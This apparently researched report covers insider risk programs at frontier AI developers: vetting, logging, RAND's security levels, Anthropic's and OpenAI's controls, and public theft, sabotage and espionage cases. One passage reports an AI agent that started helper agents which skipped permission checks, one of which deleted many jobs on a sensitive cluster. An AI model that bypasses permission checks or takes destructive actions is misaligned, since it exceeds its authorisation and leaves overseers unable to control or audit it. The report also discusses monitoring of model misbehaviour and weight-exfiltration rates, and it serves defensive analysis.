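# Insider risk programs at frontier AI developers and their limits

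## What an insider risk program is

An insider risk program is the people, rules and tools an organisation uses to prevent, detect and respond to harm by those it has trusted with access. US government agencies that use classified networks have had to run one since 2011. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability, face an unusual form of the same problem because their most valuable product is a set of files that someone could copy, and much of the knowledge behind it is held by staff whom competitors would like to hire. These companies fear leaks, theft and sabotage by their own people.

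### Who counts as an insider

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. This includes a contractor with a badge, a repair person, and a former researcher who still remembers how the model works. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) uses the word more narrowly, for a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. This report uses the broader definition, which does not imply wrongdoing, because a program has to cover everyone with access and nobody knows beforehand who will abuse it.

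Martin and Mercer also apply their definition to AI systems. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) urges the US government to test and monitor the models it deploys much as it vets and monitors its staff. The discussion here covers only human insiders.

Many insiders cause harm without meaning to. CISA distinguishes negligent employees, who know a rule and ignore it, from those who make accidental mistakes. A negligent employee might let a stranger follow them through a secure door, while another might accidentally mistype an address and send a sensitive document to a competitor. Deliberate insiders act for gain or out of a grievance, often over a promotion or bonus they didn't get.

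Some insiders act on behalf of someone outside the company. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, describes how an outsider can bribe or threaten an employee, or train a candidate and get that person hired. A recruiter may begin by offering money for copying one harmless-looking file, then reveal that the copying was a serious offence and use that as a threat to demand more. Recruiters can also hide who is behind the request. They might tell an employee who thinks the company is too secretive that the request is part of a transparency campaign, or tell one who thinks AI is moving too fast that it is part of a plan to slow AI down.

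Martin and Mercer treat intent and outside influence as two separate scales because a person can serve a foreign state without knowing it. They add that most known insiders became harmful only after joining, which limits what screening at hiring can achieve.

### What insiders could take or damage

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and whoever has them can run the model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training and pays only for the computing power to run the model. They also need to know the model's architecture (the structure the numbers fit into), but they may be able to work it out from the weights.

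Research secrets are the methods and findings behind a model, held in code, documents and people's heads. They are harder to guard than the model's weights. The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, and RAND points out that most work with them does not require reading them directly, so a company can put them behind a restrictive interface and watch for large transfers. These precautions do little to protect research secrets. An architecture, for example, takes up far less space than the weights, so an engineer can more easily send it out over a network or remember it, and many more people need to know it to do their jobs.

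A leak is an unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to an outsider. RAND's clearest example is a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023. RAND counts a model from the French developer Mistral, which appeared in January 2024, as arguably a second. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can undo the disclosure. Some disclosures that a company would call leaks are whistleblowing, which the law may protect.

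Theft means taking weights or secrets for one's own use or someone else's. For example, an engineer at an AI company commits theft by copying its training code to a private account the week before starting at a rival. The copying is also exfiltration, which means moving protected data out of an organisation without authorisation.

Sabotage is deliberate damage to a model, its training, its tests or the systems around it. A researcher with a grudge might alter the training code so that a run costing millions produces a worse model, or tamper with a safety test so that a dangerous model passes. Software that monitors outgoing data would not detect this, because the researcher doesn't have to take any files out of the company.

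### The parts of a program

The standard handbook, Carnegie Mellon University's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, sets out 22 practices in its seventh edition (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021). An employee encounters the parts of a program in roughly this order.

Vetting starts with a background check before a person's first day and may continue during employment. RAND recommends that companies screen people with access to the weights every six months. Companies also limit each person's access to what the job requires, and for the most sensitive actions they can add two-person control, which requires approval from a second authorised person. Compartmentalisation applies the same principle to knowledge, so that staff learn about their own project and little about others.

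Once the employee is at work, systems keep activity logs. Gardner and colleagues want these to record each action, who took it, when, from which machine, and whether it succeeded. Analysts then check the logs for signs of trouble, usually with behaviour analytics, which is software that flags departures from a person's or group's usual pattern. They may combine the logs with door records and information from human resources (HR), such as a list of people about to leave.

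Colleagues are another source of warnings. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that, in almost 40 percent of cases in which an employee was convicted of exfiltration, somebody had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. In the remaining cases, either nobody noticed anything or nobody mentioned it. A program needs a confidential channel for such reports, and staff who know what is worth reporting.

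When the company suspects someone, it investigates. If the facts support the suspicion, it responds with measures ranging from a conversation to a criminal complaint. Finally, when an employee leaves, the company withdraws their access and reviews their recent activity. For people who worked with valuable secrets, Gardner and colleagues recommend reviewing the period from 30 days before the resignation to 30 days after it.

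The security team can do hardly any of this alone. HR knows who has resigned, lawyers know what monitoring the law allows, and only the engineers who own a system can tell whether an odd download makes sense. CISA also recommended multi-disciplinary teams in January 2026, in guidance described in Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams*. But every extra member is another person who might leak information. The handbook therefore recommends that many departments contribute information and a small core team analyse it. It also recommends that the program report directly to the head of the organisation or a deputy, because programs under the IT department came to focus on tools and data, and those under HR on managing people. That advice is based on what the Carnegie Mellon researchers saw in organisations they worked with,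 and they offer no controlled comparison.

### One alert from trigger to closure

Suppose the analysis software at a hypothetical AI developer flags a research engineer late on a Thursday evening. In three hours he has copied thirty times as many files from the internal code repository as anyone on his team usually copies in a week. Gardner and colleagues leave it to each organisation to settle in advance who may decide what, so the division of labour in this example is one plausible version.

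An analyst on the core team opens the alert on Friday morning. She must decide whether to close it as explained or escalate it. She sees in the logs that the files are training code and were successfully copied to the engineer's work laptop. She also sees in the HR feed that he resigned nine days ago, so she escalates the alert.

The program manager consults the company's lawyers before deciding whether to open an inquiry. The lawyers decide whether the proposed search of the employee's records is lawful. They also check that the employee has no complaint pending through the whistleblowing channel, since the program must not be used to monitor people who have raised legitimate concerns.

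The inquiry begins quietly once the lawyers approve it, and no one tells the engineer's manager. HR decides how much of the engineer's personnel file the team needs, and releases his resignation date but nothing about his health or pay. The IT department supplies logs starting 30 days before he resigned. Using a technique from the handbook, the program manager requests the records of two whole teams so that the person who pulls them cannot tell whom the inquiry concerns.

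By Monday afternoon the records have an innocent explanation. The laptop sent the files to a company server that belongs to the colleague taking over his project, and a handover plan in the team's shared folder lists the same directories. Nothing went to a USB stick, a private email address or a personal cloud account. The program manager closes the case as a false positive, meaning an innocent act that a test flagged as suspect, writes down the reason, and asks the analysts to adjust the rule for people who are handing over work. Nobody tells the team about the case. Gardner and colleagues warn that no one can fully retract an allegation of this kind, because those who heard it remember it even after the person is cleared.

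If the files had gone to a private account, more senior people would make the decisions. The lawyers would decide how to preserve the laptop as evidence and whether to call the police. The head of security would decide when IT cuts off his access, and a senior executive would decide with HR whether to dismiss him. If he were dismissed, guards might escort him out of the building.

### Where these programs came from

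The handbook grew out of research on insider incidents that CERT, a cybersecurity group in Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, began with the US Secret Service in 2001. According to the Software Engineering Institute's *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats*, the first edition, in 2005, described twelve practices that would have prevented or detected the malicious activity in 150 cases from American critical infrastructure between 1996 and 2002. By 2021 the collection had grown to more than 3,000 publicly known cases, in each of which a court had convicted the perpetrator or found that person liable. The advice is therefore not based on thefts that nobody noticed or that employers settled privately.

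In the US government, the push for insider risk programs came from one disclosure. Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had authorised access to classified files and passed large numbers of them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them in 2010. According to the White House's *Safeguarding the U.S. Government's Classified Information and Networks* (2011), a committee then reviewed how agencies handled classified information, and President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 on 7 October 2011.

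The order *Structural Reforms To Improve the Security of Classified Networks* (Federal Register, 2011) requires every agency that operates or uses classified computer networks to have a program for detecting and preventing insider threats. It set up a task force under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence and gave it a year to issue binding minimum standards. It also forbids the bodies it creates from deterring or detecting disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. Rules for defence contractors followed. The order does not apply to a commercial developer's own unclassified networks, but the advice such companies now get includes similar measures.

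### RAND's five security levels

The most detailed version of that advice for AI developers is RAND's scale of security levels, SL1 to SL5. For each level, RAND names an attacker that a company should be able to stop and lists the minimum measures it thinks are needed.

| Level | Attacker to stop | Measures that concern staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security training for new staff |
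| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Regular training; drills with fake phishing messages |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Insider threat program; two-person approval of sensitive code; caps on access to weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Advanced insider program in two tiers; occasional integrity tests |
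| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works alone with the weights |

RAND's security levels first cover insider threats at SL3. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2 but leaves them out of that level, so a developer can do everything on the SL2 list and still be vulnerable to its own staff. At SL3, the insider program should follow CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*, which the agency revised in September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. RAND would let at most 20 people copy the weights.

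One option at SL3 is to limit researchers who need to run their own code on the weights to one gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one person would need more than 80 years to extract a one-terabyte model. RAND advises assuming that a tenth of the data or less might be useful, and extracting a tenth would take about eight years. Fifty such accounts, the most RAND suggests allowing, could together extract that much in two months. The allowance is therefore a strong defence against one dishonest researcher, but a much weaker one against an attacker who controls many accounts.

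SL4 has two tiers. The first covers everyone with access to internal systems and is modelled on the national policy that came out of the 2011 order. The second covers people with direct access to the weights and is modelled on the Personnel Reliability Program, the US military's scheme for certifying people who work with nuclear weapons. The step from SL3 to SL4 matters because the scale ranks attackers by their resources. RAND put insiders at SL3 because stopping them costs about as much as stopping a criminal syndicate, and its standard example is a disgruntled employee. An engineer whom a foreign intelligence service has trained and placed in the company belongs at a higher level. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5.

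These lists are based on expert judgement, and RAND presents them as a rough guide rather than a certification standard. It interviewed 32 people, two of them specialists in insider threats. They generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, but disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the low tens at most, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. The scale covers only the theft of weights. RAND deliberately excluded the protection of architecture, training data and source code, so a company could meet every requirement of SL3 and still lose its research secrets through casual conversation.

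## What frontier AI developers do about insiders

AI developers keep much of their insider risk programs secret because a full description would help a thief plan around them. Anthropic (2026) gives this as one reason for cutting details from the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out its security goals. Anthropic shares the uncut version with its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an outside body that helps choose the board) and every full-time employee, so the cuts hide the plans from outsiders but not from staff.

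Anthropic has published more about its measures than OpenAI has, as the 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out. Much of what is known about OpenAI's program comes from journalists and their unnamed sources.

### How Anthropic guards its model weights

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists ten controls that protect the weights of its stronger models. The two that matter most against insiders are a rule that a second employee must approve access and a limit on how fast data can leave. Anthropic had already named both in a May 2025 report on its safeguards.

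Two-person control works roughly as follows when an engineer needs to fix a fault in a system that holds the weights. She has no permanent permission to open them, so she files a request explaining why she needs access. If a second employee approves it, she confirms her identity with a hardware key, a small device that someone who had stolen only her password would not have. She then gets temporary access with the fewest permissions the job allows. She can connect only from a computer that Anthropic manages and from an approved network location. If her account has special privileges, she has to log in again every hour.

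Part of this sequence comes from an October 2024 plan that Anthropic (2026) still displays on its policy page and describes as non-binding. The February report confirms the second approval, the hardware keys and the checks on device, location and session length. Anthropic blacked out part of its entry on two-person control, and the public part does not specify how many people can approve requests or what they must check. These details matter because the rule stops a lone thief only if the second employee reads and understands the request.

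The limit on outgoing data works because the weights are so large. Anthropic caps the speed at which data can leave the sensitive parts of its network, though it does not publish the cap. Copying a two-terabyte model would take under six hours at 100 megabytes a second, but 23 days at one megabyte a second. The longer the copying takes, the better the chance that monitoring software flags the transfer and the security team stops it. A separate control keeps people from getting around the cap by writing the weights to cloud storage outside Anthropic's perimeter.

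Anthropic has also looked into moving its work onto isolated networks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in May 2026 the company doubted this was feasible within one or two years. By October it had built test environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had postponed work on the accompanying physical security.

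According to the same page, Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's output comes from a specific set of weights. The check should reveal sabotage if somebody secretly altered or swapped a model after training. It would not reveal tampering with the training itself, because the damaged weights would then be the approved ones.

These controls do little to protect research secrets, which take up far less space than weights. To protect secrets, the October 2024 plan set out clearance levels and compartments that covered training techniques. It also included fake model weights as bait for thieves, simulated insider attacks, sweeps of the offices for listening devices, and an insider threat program that would encourage staff to report risks. Anthropic wrote at the time that many of the planned measures already existed, but did not identify them. In November 2026 it told the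 Financial Times that it runs strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). That confirms a program exists, but not what the monitoring covers or how many people do it.

More is known about how Anthropic monitors its employees' use of AI models, although it built those monitors to catch misbehaving models rather than dishonest people. According to a blog commentary on the company's second risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the monitors check a quarter of the most consequential actions that common coding agents take but as little as 0.02 percent of some other internal traffic, and about 50 cases a week reach human reviewers.

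Some Anthropic employees' use of AI leaves no record. One of these employees gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent started helper agents that skipped permission checks. One helper deleted a large number of jobs, which Anthropic discovered only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no log to confirm this. A malicious employee could have given the agent the same task as easily as a careless one. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the helpers, but its monitoring still misses some employees and some use of sensitive clusters.

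Insider risk also extends to contractors. According to the commentary, roughly 50,000 people rate and correct Anthropic's models through outside vendors, and only the vendors vet them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at such vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. One of those models was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and shut off the access within 90 minutes. The contractors did not access any model weights.

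### Which insiders Anthropic's policy leaves out

Anthropic does not claim that its controls would stop every insider. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, matches safeguards to the danger a model poses, and the stronger set that now protects its leading models is called ASL-3. Until May 2025, the only insiders outside the scope of the ASL-3 security standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled insiders under a government's influence. Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

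"Sophisticated" here refers to an insider's access, not skill. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, quotes the definitions from version 2.2 of the policy. A basic insider has no permanent or temporary access to systems that process the weights. A sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request temporary access. An expert hacker in the finance department who cannot request access would count as basic, while a new engineer who can request it would count as sophisticated. Anthropic therefore promised protection against basic insiders but not sophisticated ones. Two-person control is still an obstacle to sophisticated insiders, but Anthropic does not guarantee that it would stop them.

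Habryka's own complaint was about people at the cloud companies that run Anthropic's model, Claude. In Version 2.2, Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their own data centres, so they have copies of the weights on their machines. An executive at one of these companies could order a team to take the weights, and Habryka argued that a competent team with physical access to the machines would succeed without much difficulty.

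Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections everywhere, including in cloud environments. He later said that the May 2025 exclusion addressed the complaint. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He pointed to CISA's definition, under which anyone with authorised access is an insider, and doubted that cloud companies have teams for stealing from their partners. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6 percent that any of the three companies would think such a theft worth attempting within a year.

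Both sides thought the theft unlikely, but they disagreed about what the policy had promised. CISA's definition of "insider" supports Karnofsky's reading, but that reading makes the exclusion much larger. Habryka estimated that it would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and Habryka answered that the policy's test was access to the machines. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

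Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 but still excluded sophisticated insiders. It had found the old lists of required controls too rigid, and it now describes its security in periodic risk reports instead. The February report defines sophisticated insiders by the same test of access but leaves unclear whether a cloud company's staff count. It says that stopping sophisticated insiders would take security investments beyond what Anthropic has achieved. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and appears to be the current version. The August risk report still excludes sophisticated insiders and states that no frontier developer can yet stop them, according to the blog commentary.

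### OpenAI's insider risk team and years of staff warnings

OpenAI has an insider risk team that works to keep model weights and other software details from reaching outsiders. Zafar (2025), citing The Information, reports in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* that the company dismissed some of the team's members in 2025. OpenAI confirmed the changes and said it needed them because it faced a wider range of threats as it grew. Zafar does not say how many people were dismissed or whether OpenAI replaced them, so the company may have either shrunk the team or reorganised it.

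In August 2025 OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as global head of corporate security. It has also restricted movement inside its offices. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, describes turnstiles and "tented spaces" that close off parts of the offices, and private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules.

These physical barriers don't limit what employees can read on their screens, which is the subject of a November 2026 Reuters story published by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that staff had begun raising security concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Staff took their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google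 and Anthropic than about security.

Their complaint was largely about a lack of compartmentalisation. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository (a monorepo), and anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The repository was so dense and complicated that it may once have deterred some would-be thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material.

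OpenAI disputes how much this exposed. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain model weights or critical details of the models. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said that OpenAI invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions "show that programme doing its job". Three weeks earlier, federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in a conference room.

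The two accounts are mostly compatible because the sources describe earlier years of openness and the company describes its current rules. Neither indicates how much research an ordinary employee can still read.

Two months earlier, researchers at the security start-up Hacktron had used two software flaws to take over OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, according to *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026). Through one employee's coding agent, they reached the shared repository less than 72 hours after starting from a bug in OpenAI's community forum. They submitted one harmless change for review and stopped, without reading the source code. Their work confirms that a single employee's account could give access to the repository, but it doesn't settle the dispute over what the repository contained.

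Reuters also reported that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work. That figure came from one unnamed source. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that 25 percent of its *product* engineers took part in a security sprint, a concentrated push to find and fix weaknesses. If both refer to the same effort, the move may have been temporary. Fixing weaknesses would make a break-in like Hacktron's harder, but it would do less about an employee who reads files that the rules allow them to read.

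OpenAI plans another sprint, with researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral Systems, but has not announced a date. It also told Reuters that its internal tools now get regular security reviews. Will DePue, a researcher who left the company in April 2026, doubts that any leading developer will go far enough. He wrote that with competition so tense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

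### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The Financial Times reported that Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval before a visit. This physical separation keeps the rest of Meta away from the lab's work but does not limit what people inside the lab can see or copy.

For Google DeepMind and xAI, outside estimates describe the whole industry, not how either company handles insiders. Lisa Thiergart co-leads a task force that wants American developers to be able to reach SL5, the top of RAND's scale. In a May 2025 talk (Thiergart 2025, *Security*), she put most frontier developers at the end of SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few that might have begun on SL4 and some much further behind. This was her own estimate, because the companies do not publish their levels. She also said that most people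 regard Google as one of the leaders in security. Google hosts the weights of Anthropic, one of its competitors.

A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated the leading companies at roughly SL3, the first of RAND's levels that covers insiders. A company can meet that level against criminal gangs but not against its own engineers. The rating seems too high for Anthropic, whose own standard doesn't cover any insider who can access the systems that process the weights.

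### Recruits from intelligence agencies

OpenAI and Anthropic have started hiring people who used to catch or run spies. According to the Financial Times report that Constantin summarises, OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. Anthropic has hired from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency. In 2025, Anthropic set up a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, who has twice been deputy director of the CIA.

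These appointments suggest that the companies now worry about agents of foreign states as well as employees with a grudge. Before its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic also warned investors, in a filing with the US securities regulator, that people had applied for jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. The filing added that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. Anthropic's security standard excludes this kind of insider, so the company is hiring specialists to counter a threat that it does not yet claim it can stop. Neither company has disclosed through the Financial Times how many such specialists it employs or what powers they have over colleagues.

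### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can read Anthropic's list of ten controls but can't tell how well the controls work. In the August 2026 report, the company blacked out its caveats on six of the ten, and readers can't tell which six, according to the blog commentary. Anthropic says it has tried to align its program with standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which outside auditors routinely use to assess companies. These standards cover information security in any business, and Anthropic had to extend them to address the theft of model weights.

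METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has come closer to the subject. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the part of the August report that deals with misbehaving AI models. According to the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), that part includes a short passage on weight security but is not about dishonest staff. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication, though METR states that it made no redactions and that the conclusions did not change. A review of this kind can find weak arguments in a report but cannot establish whether the second employee really reads the access requests.

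A METR staff member also spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring of internal AI use and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. METR expects different terms for future work, so later reviews may go deeper. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has also let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

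## Known cases of theft, spying and sabotage by AI company staff

Outsiders can also judge insider risk programs from court papers and company statements about cases in which someone got around one. Six such cases are public in enough detail to follow, not counting those of staff dismissed for disclosing information. Only the Google case has led to a criminal conviction, and much of what follows is allegation.

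### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer. He worked on software for the data centres where Google trains and runs AI models, so he had legitimate access to confidential files about the chips, the machines built around them and the programs that make thousands of chips work together.

According to the indictment, Ding began uploading such files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and kept doing so for about a year. He copied them in a way that hid their origin from Google's monitoring. A revised indictment in February 2025 put the total at more than a thousand files. Within weeks of the first upload, a Chinese start-up had offered him a job as its chief technology officer, and by May 2023 he had founded his own AI company in China. He did not tell Google about either. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the entrance to a Google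 building in the United States, so the door records showed him at work.

Google came close to catching Ding in early December 2023, when it noticed him uploading more files from China. He told a company investigator that he wanted evidence of the work he had done, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He still had his access when he resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own company. Google then cut off his access, searched older records of his network activity and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was 19 months old.

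The logs already contained the evidence, but nobody had searched far enough back. Carnegie Mellon's handbook recommends a 30-day look-back for departing staff. That would have caught Ding's December upload but missed the main theft, which had stopped almost eight months before he resigned. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

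Prosecutors charged him with stealing trade secrets and with economic espionage, which is theft meant to benefit a foreign government. Swift and Miller (2025), in *Former Google engineer accused of stealing AI secrets faces US trial*, reported that the judge, Vince Chhabria, had reservations about a key expert witness for the defence. Eslinger (2026), in *Ex-Google Engineer Stole AI Secrets To Help China, Jury Told*, reported that when the trial opened in January 2026, a prosecutor told the jury that greed had driven Ding to take thousands of confidential documents, start a company and offer Google's secrets to China.

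According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), his lawyer, Lora Krsulich, argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret and that prosecutors were turning Google's employee rules into criminal law. The defence did not depend on denying that he had copied them. "You can be a bad employee," she told the jury. "That is not a crime." Her argument matters to any developer that hopes to rely on the courts, because US law protects information as a trade secret only if its secrecy gives it value and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A company that gives all its staff access to everything therefore weakens its own case against an employee who steals from it.

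A jury convicted Ding at the end of January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

### Photographs of screens

A second Google case is less about AI, since the alleged secrets concern processor security, but it shows a weakness that every AI developer shares. In the *Indictment* (2026), filed on 18 February in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, prosecutors accuse engineer Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister of taking trade secrets from Google and other technology companies where they worked. These are allegations, and the law presumes all three innocent.

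Google's security systems detected Ghandali's activity in August 2023, according to the charges, and the company revoked her access. She signed a statement that she had not shared Google's confidential information with outsiders. If the charges are true, she still had the material when she signed, as in Ding's case.

The couple's alleged later methods left far less for software to detect. The Department of Justice (2026) alleges that they kept opening Google files stored on their personal devices and spent months photographing hundreds of screens that showed confidential information from Google and a second company. It also alleges that Ghandali used her phone to take about 24 photographs of her husband's work screen the night before they flew to Iran in December 2023, and that the photographs were opened on one of her devices while they were there.

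Photographing a document doesn't transfer a file or send anything over the company network, so a log can record at most that Khosravi opened a document he was allowed to open. Photography is too slow for copying model weights but fast enough for copying a page of research notes.

### Xuechen Li and xAI

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. Li had joined in early 2024, when the company was small, and helped develop and train Grok. xAI's complaint alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system and then tried to cover his tracks. He resigned three days later. By then he had accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI stock.

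xAI says that it discovered the copying on 11 August, while reviewing logs from its security software. That was 17 days after the alleged act and two weeks after Li had left. According to the complaint, he then admitted in a handwritten note that he had taken files. In early September a federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor.

If these claims in a civil suit are accurate, xAI's monitoring did much better than Google's had with Ding, detecting the transfer within weeks rather than a year and a half. That was still too late to prevent it. Once a copy has been outside the company for 17 days, a court can order its return and forbid its use, but nobody can be sure that no other copy exists. Li gave notice three days after the transfer, so a review that day of his recent activity, the kind of review the handbook recommends, would have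 covered it.

Later that month xAI sued OpenAI as well, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to get at its secrets, which OpenAI denied.

### Disrupted training at ByteDance

The best-known accusation of sabotage is against an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok and develops large language models. In October 2024 ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed the intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training. The intern worked in the team that builds technology for ByteDance's commercial products and had access to the code and computing resources for the team's research project.

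In a notice to staff that November, ByteDance said that the intern had tampered with code in June and July out of unhappiness with how the team allocated resources. That motive would fit the handbook's description of an insider with a grievance. ByteDance added that the former intern had denied the attacks to others and blamed someone else. It did not publish how it had traced the damage. The exact time to discovery is therefore unknown, but it was less than three months, because the tampering began in June and the intern was dismissed in August.

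According to rumours on Chinese social media, the incident affected more than 8,000 chips and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims seriously exaggerated and said that neither its commercial services nor its large language models were harmed. The company has an obvious reason to play down the damage, but it sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), and it would have had reason to ask for more if it had lost tens of millions of dollars.

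Sabotage of a training run can be hard to tell from ordinary failure. Runs crash or produce disappointing models for many innocent reasons, and a team may spend weeks looking for a bug before anyone wonders whether a colleague put it there deliberately.

### Unauthorised changes to Grok

xAI has twice blamed an employee for altering Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a user's question. Changing a few lines of this text changes the behaviour of the public product without touching the weights.

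In February 2025 users found that Grok's instructions included one to ignore sources that said Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then a senior engineer at xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone and that the company had reversed it once users pointed it out. By his account the employee meant to help, which would make them a careless insider rather than a hostile one.

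The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X. xAI said the next day that somebody had circumvented its code review process and made an unauthorised modification directing Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. It did not name the person or give a motive. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

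Whether the May change was sabotage depends on the person's intention, which xAI has never described. The incident does show that one person got past an existing review rule, which two-person control is supposed to prevent. In both episodes, members of the public raised the alarm. They could do so because the effect was crude and visible to anyone using the product. Users would not have noticed if an insider had made Grok slightly less careful in answering some rare kind of question.

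### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI in July 2025. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* describes him as an engineer on the product team. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly intercepting conversations, and the law presumes him innocent.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI concluded that somebody had installed it on about 28 September, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Executives met there to discuss unpublished research, product plans, technical progress and dealings with governments. Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or join those meetings.

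The room had no security camera when the recording device was placed there. OpenAI has said it used its own models to understand the recorder and where it came from, and that this led to a specific employee. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) describes the more conventional evidence in the complaint. Cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded Alfozan close to the room nearly a dozen times in September. He had also repeatedly used a workplace software tool to ask about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and it filmed him coming in and checking behind the television. In the same week, staff opened an unattended bag in another room and found his wallet, identification and a second, similar recorder.

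The film dates from 5 October, five days after the discovery. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) says it shows Alfozan planting the device. But according to the Justice Department's dates, the device was already in place a week earlier, and the film shows someone coming back to look for it.

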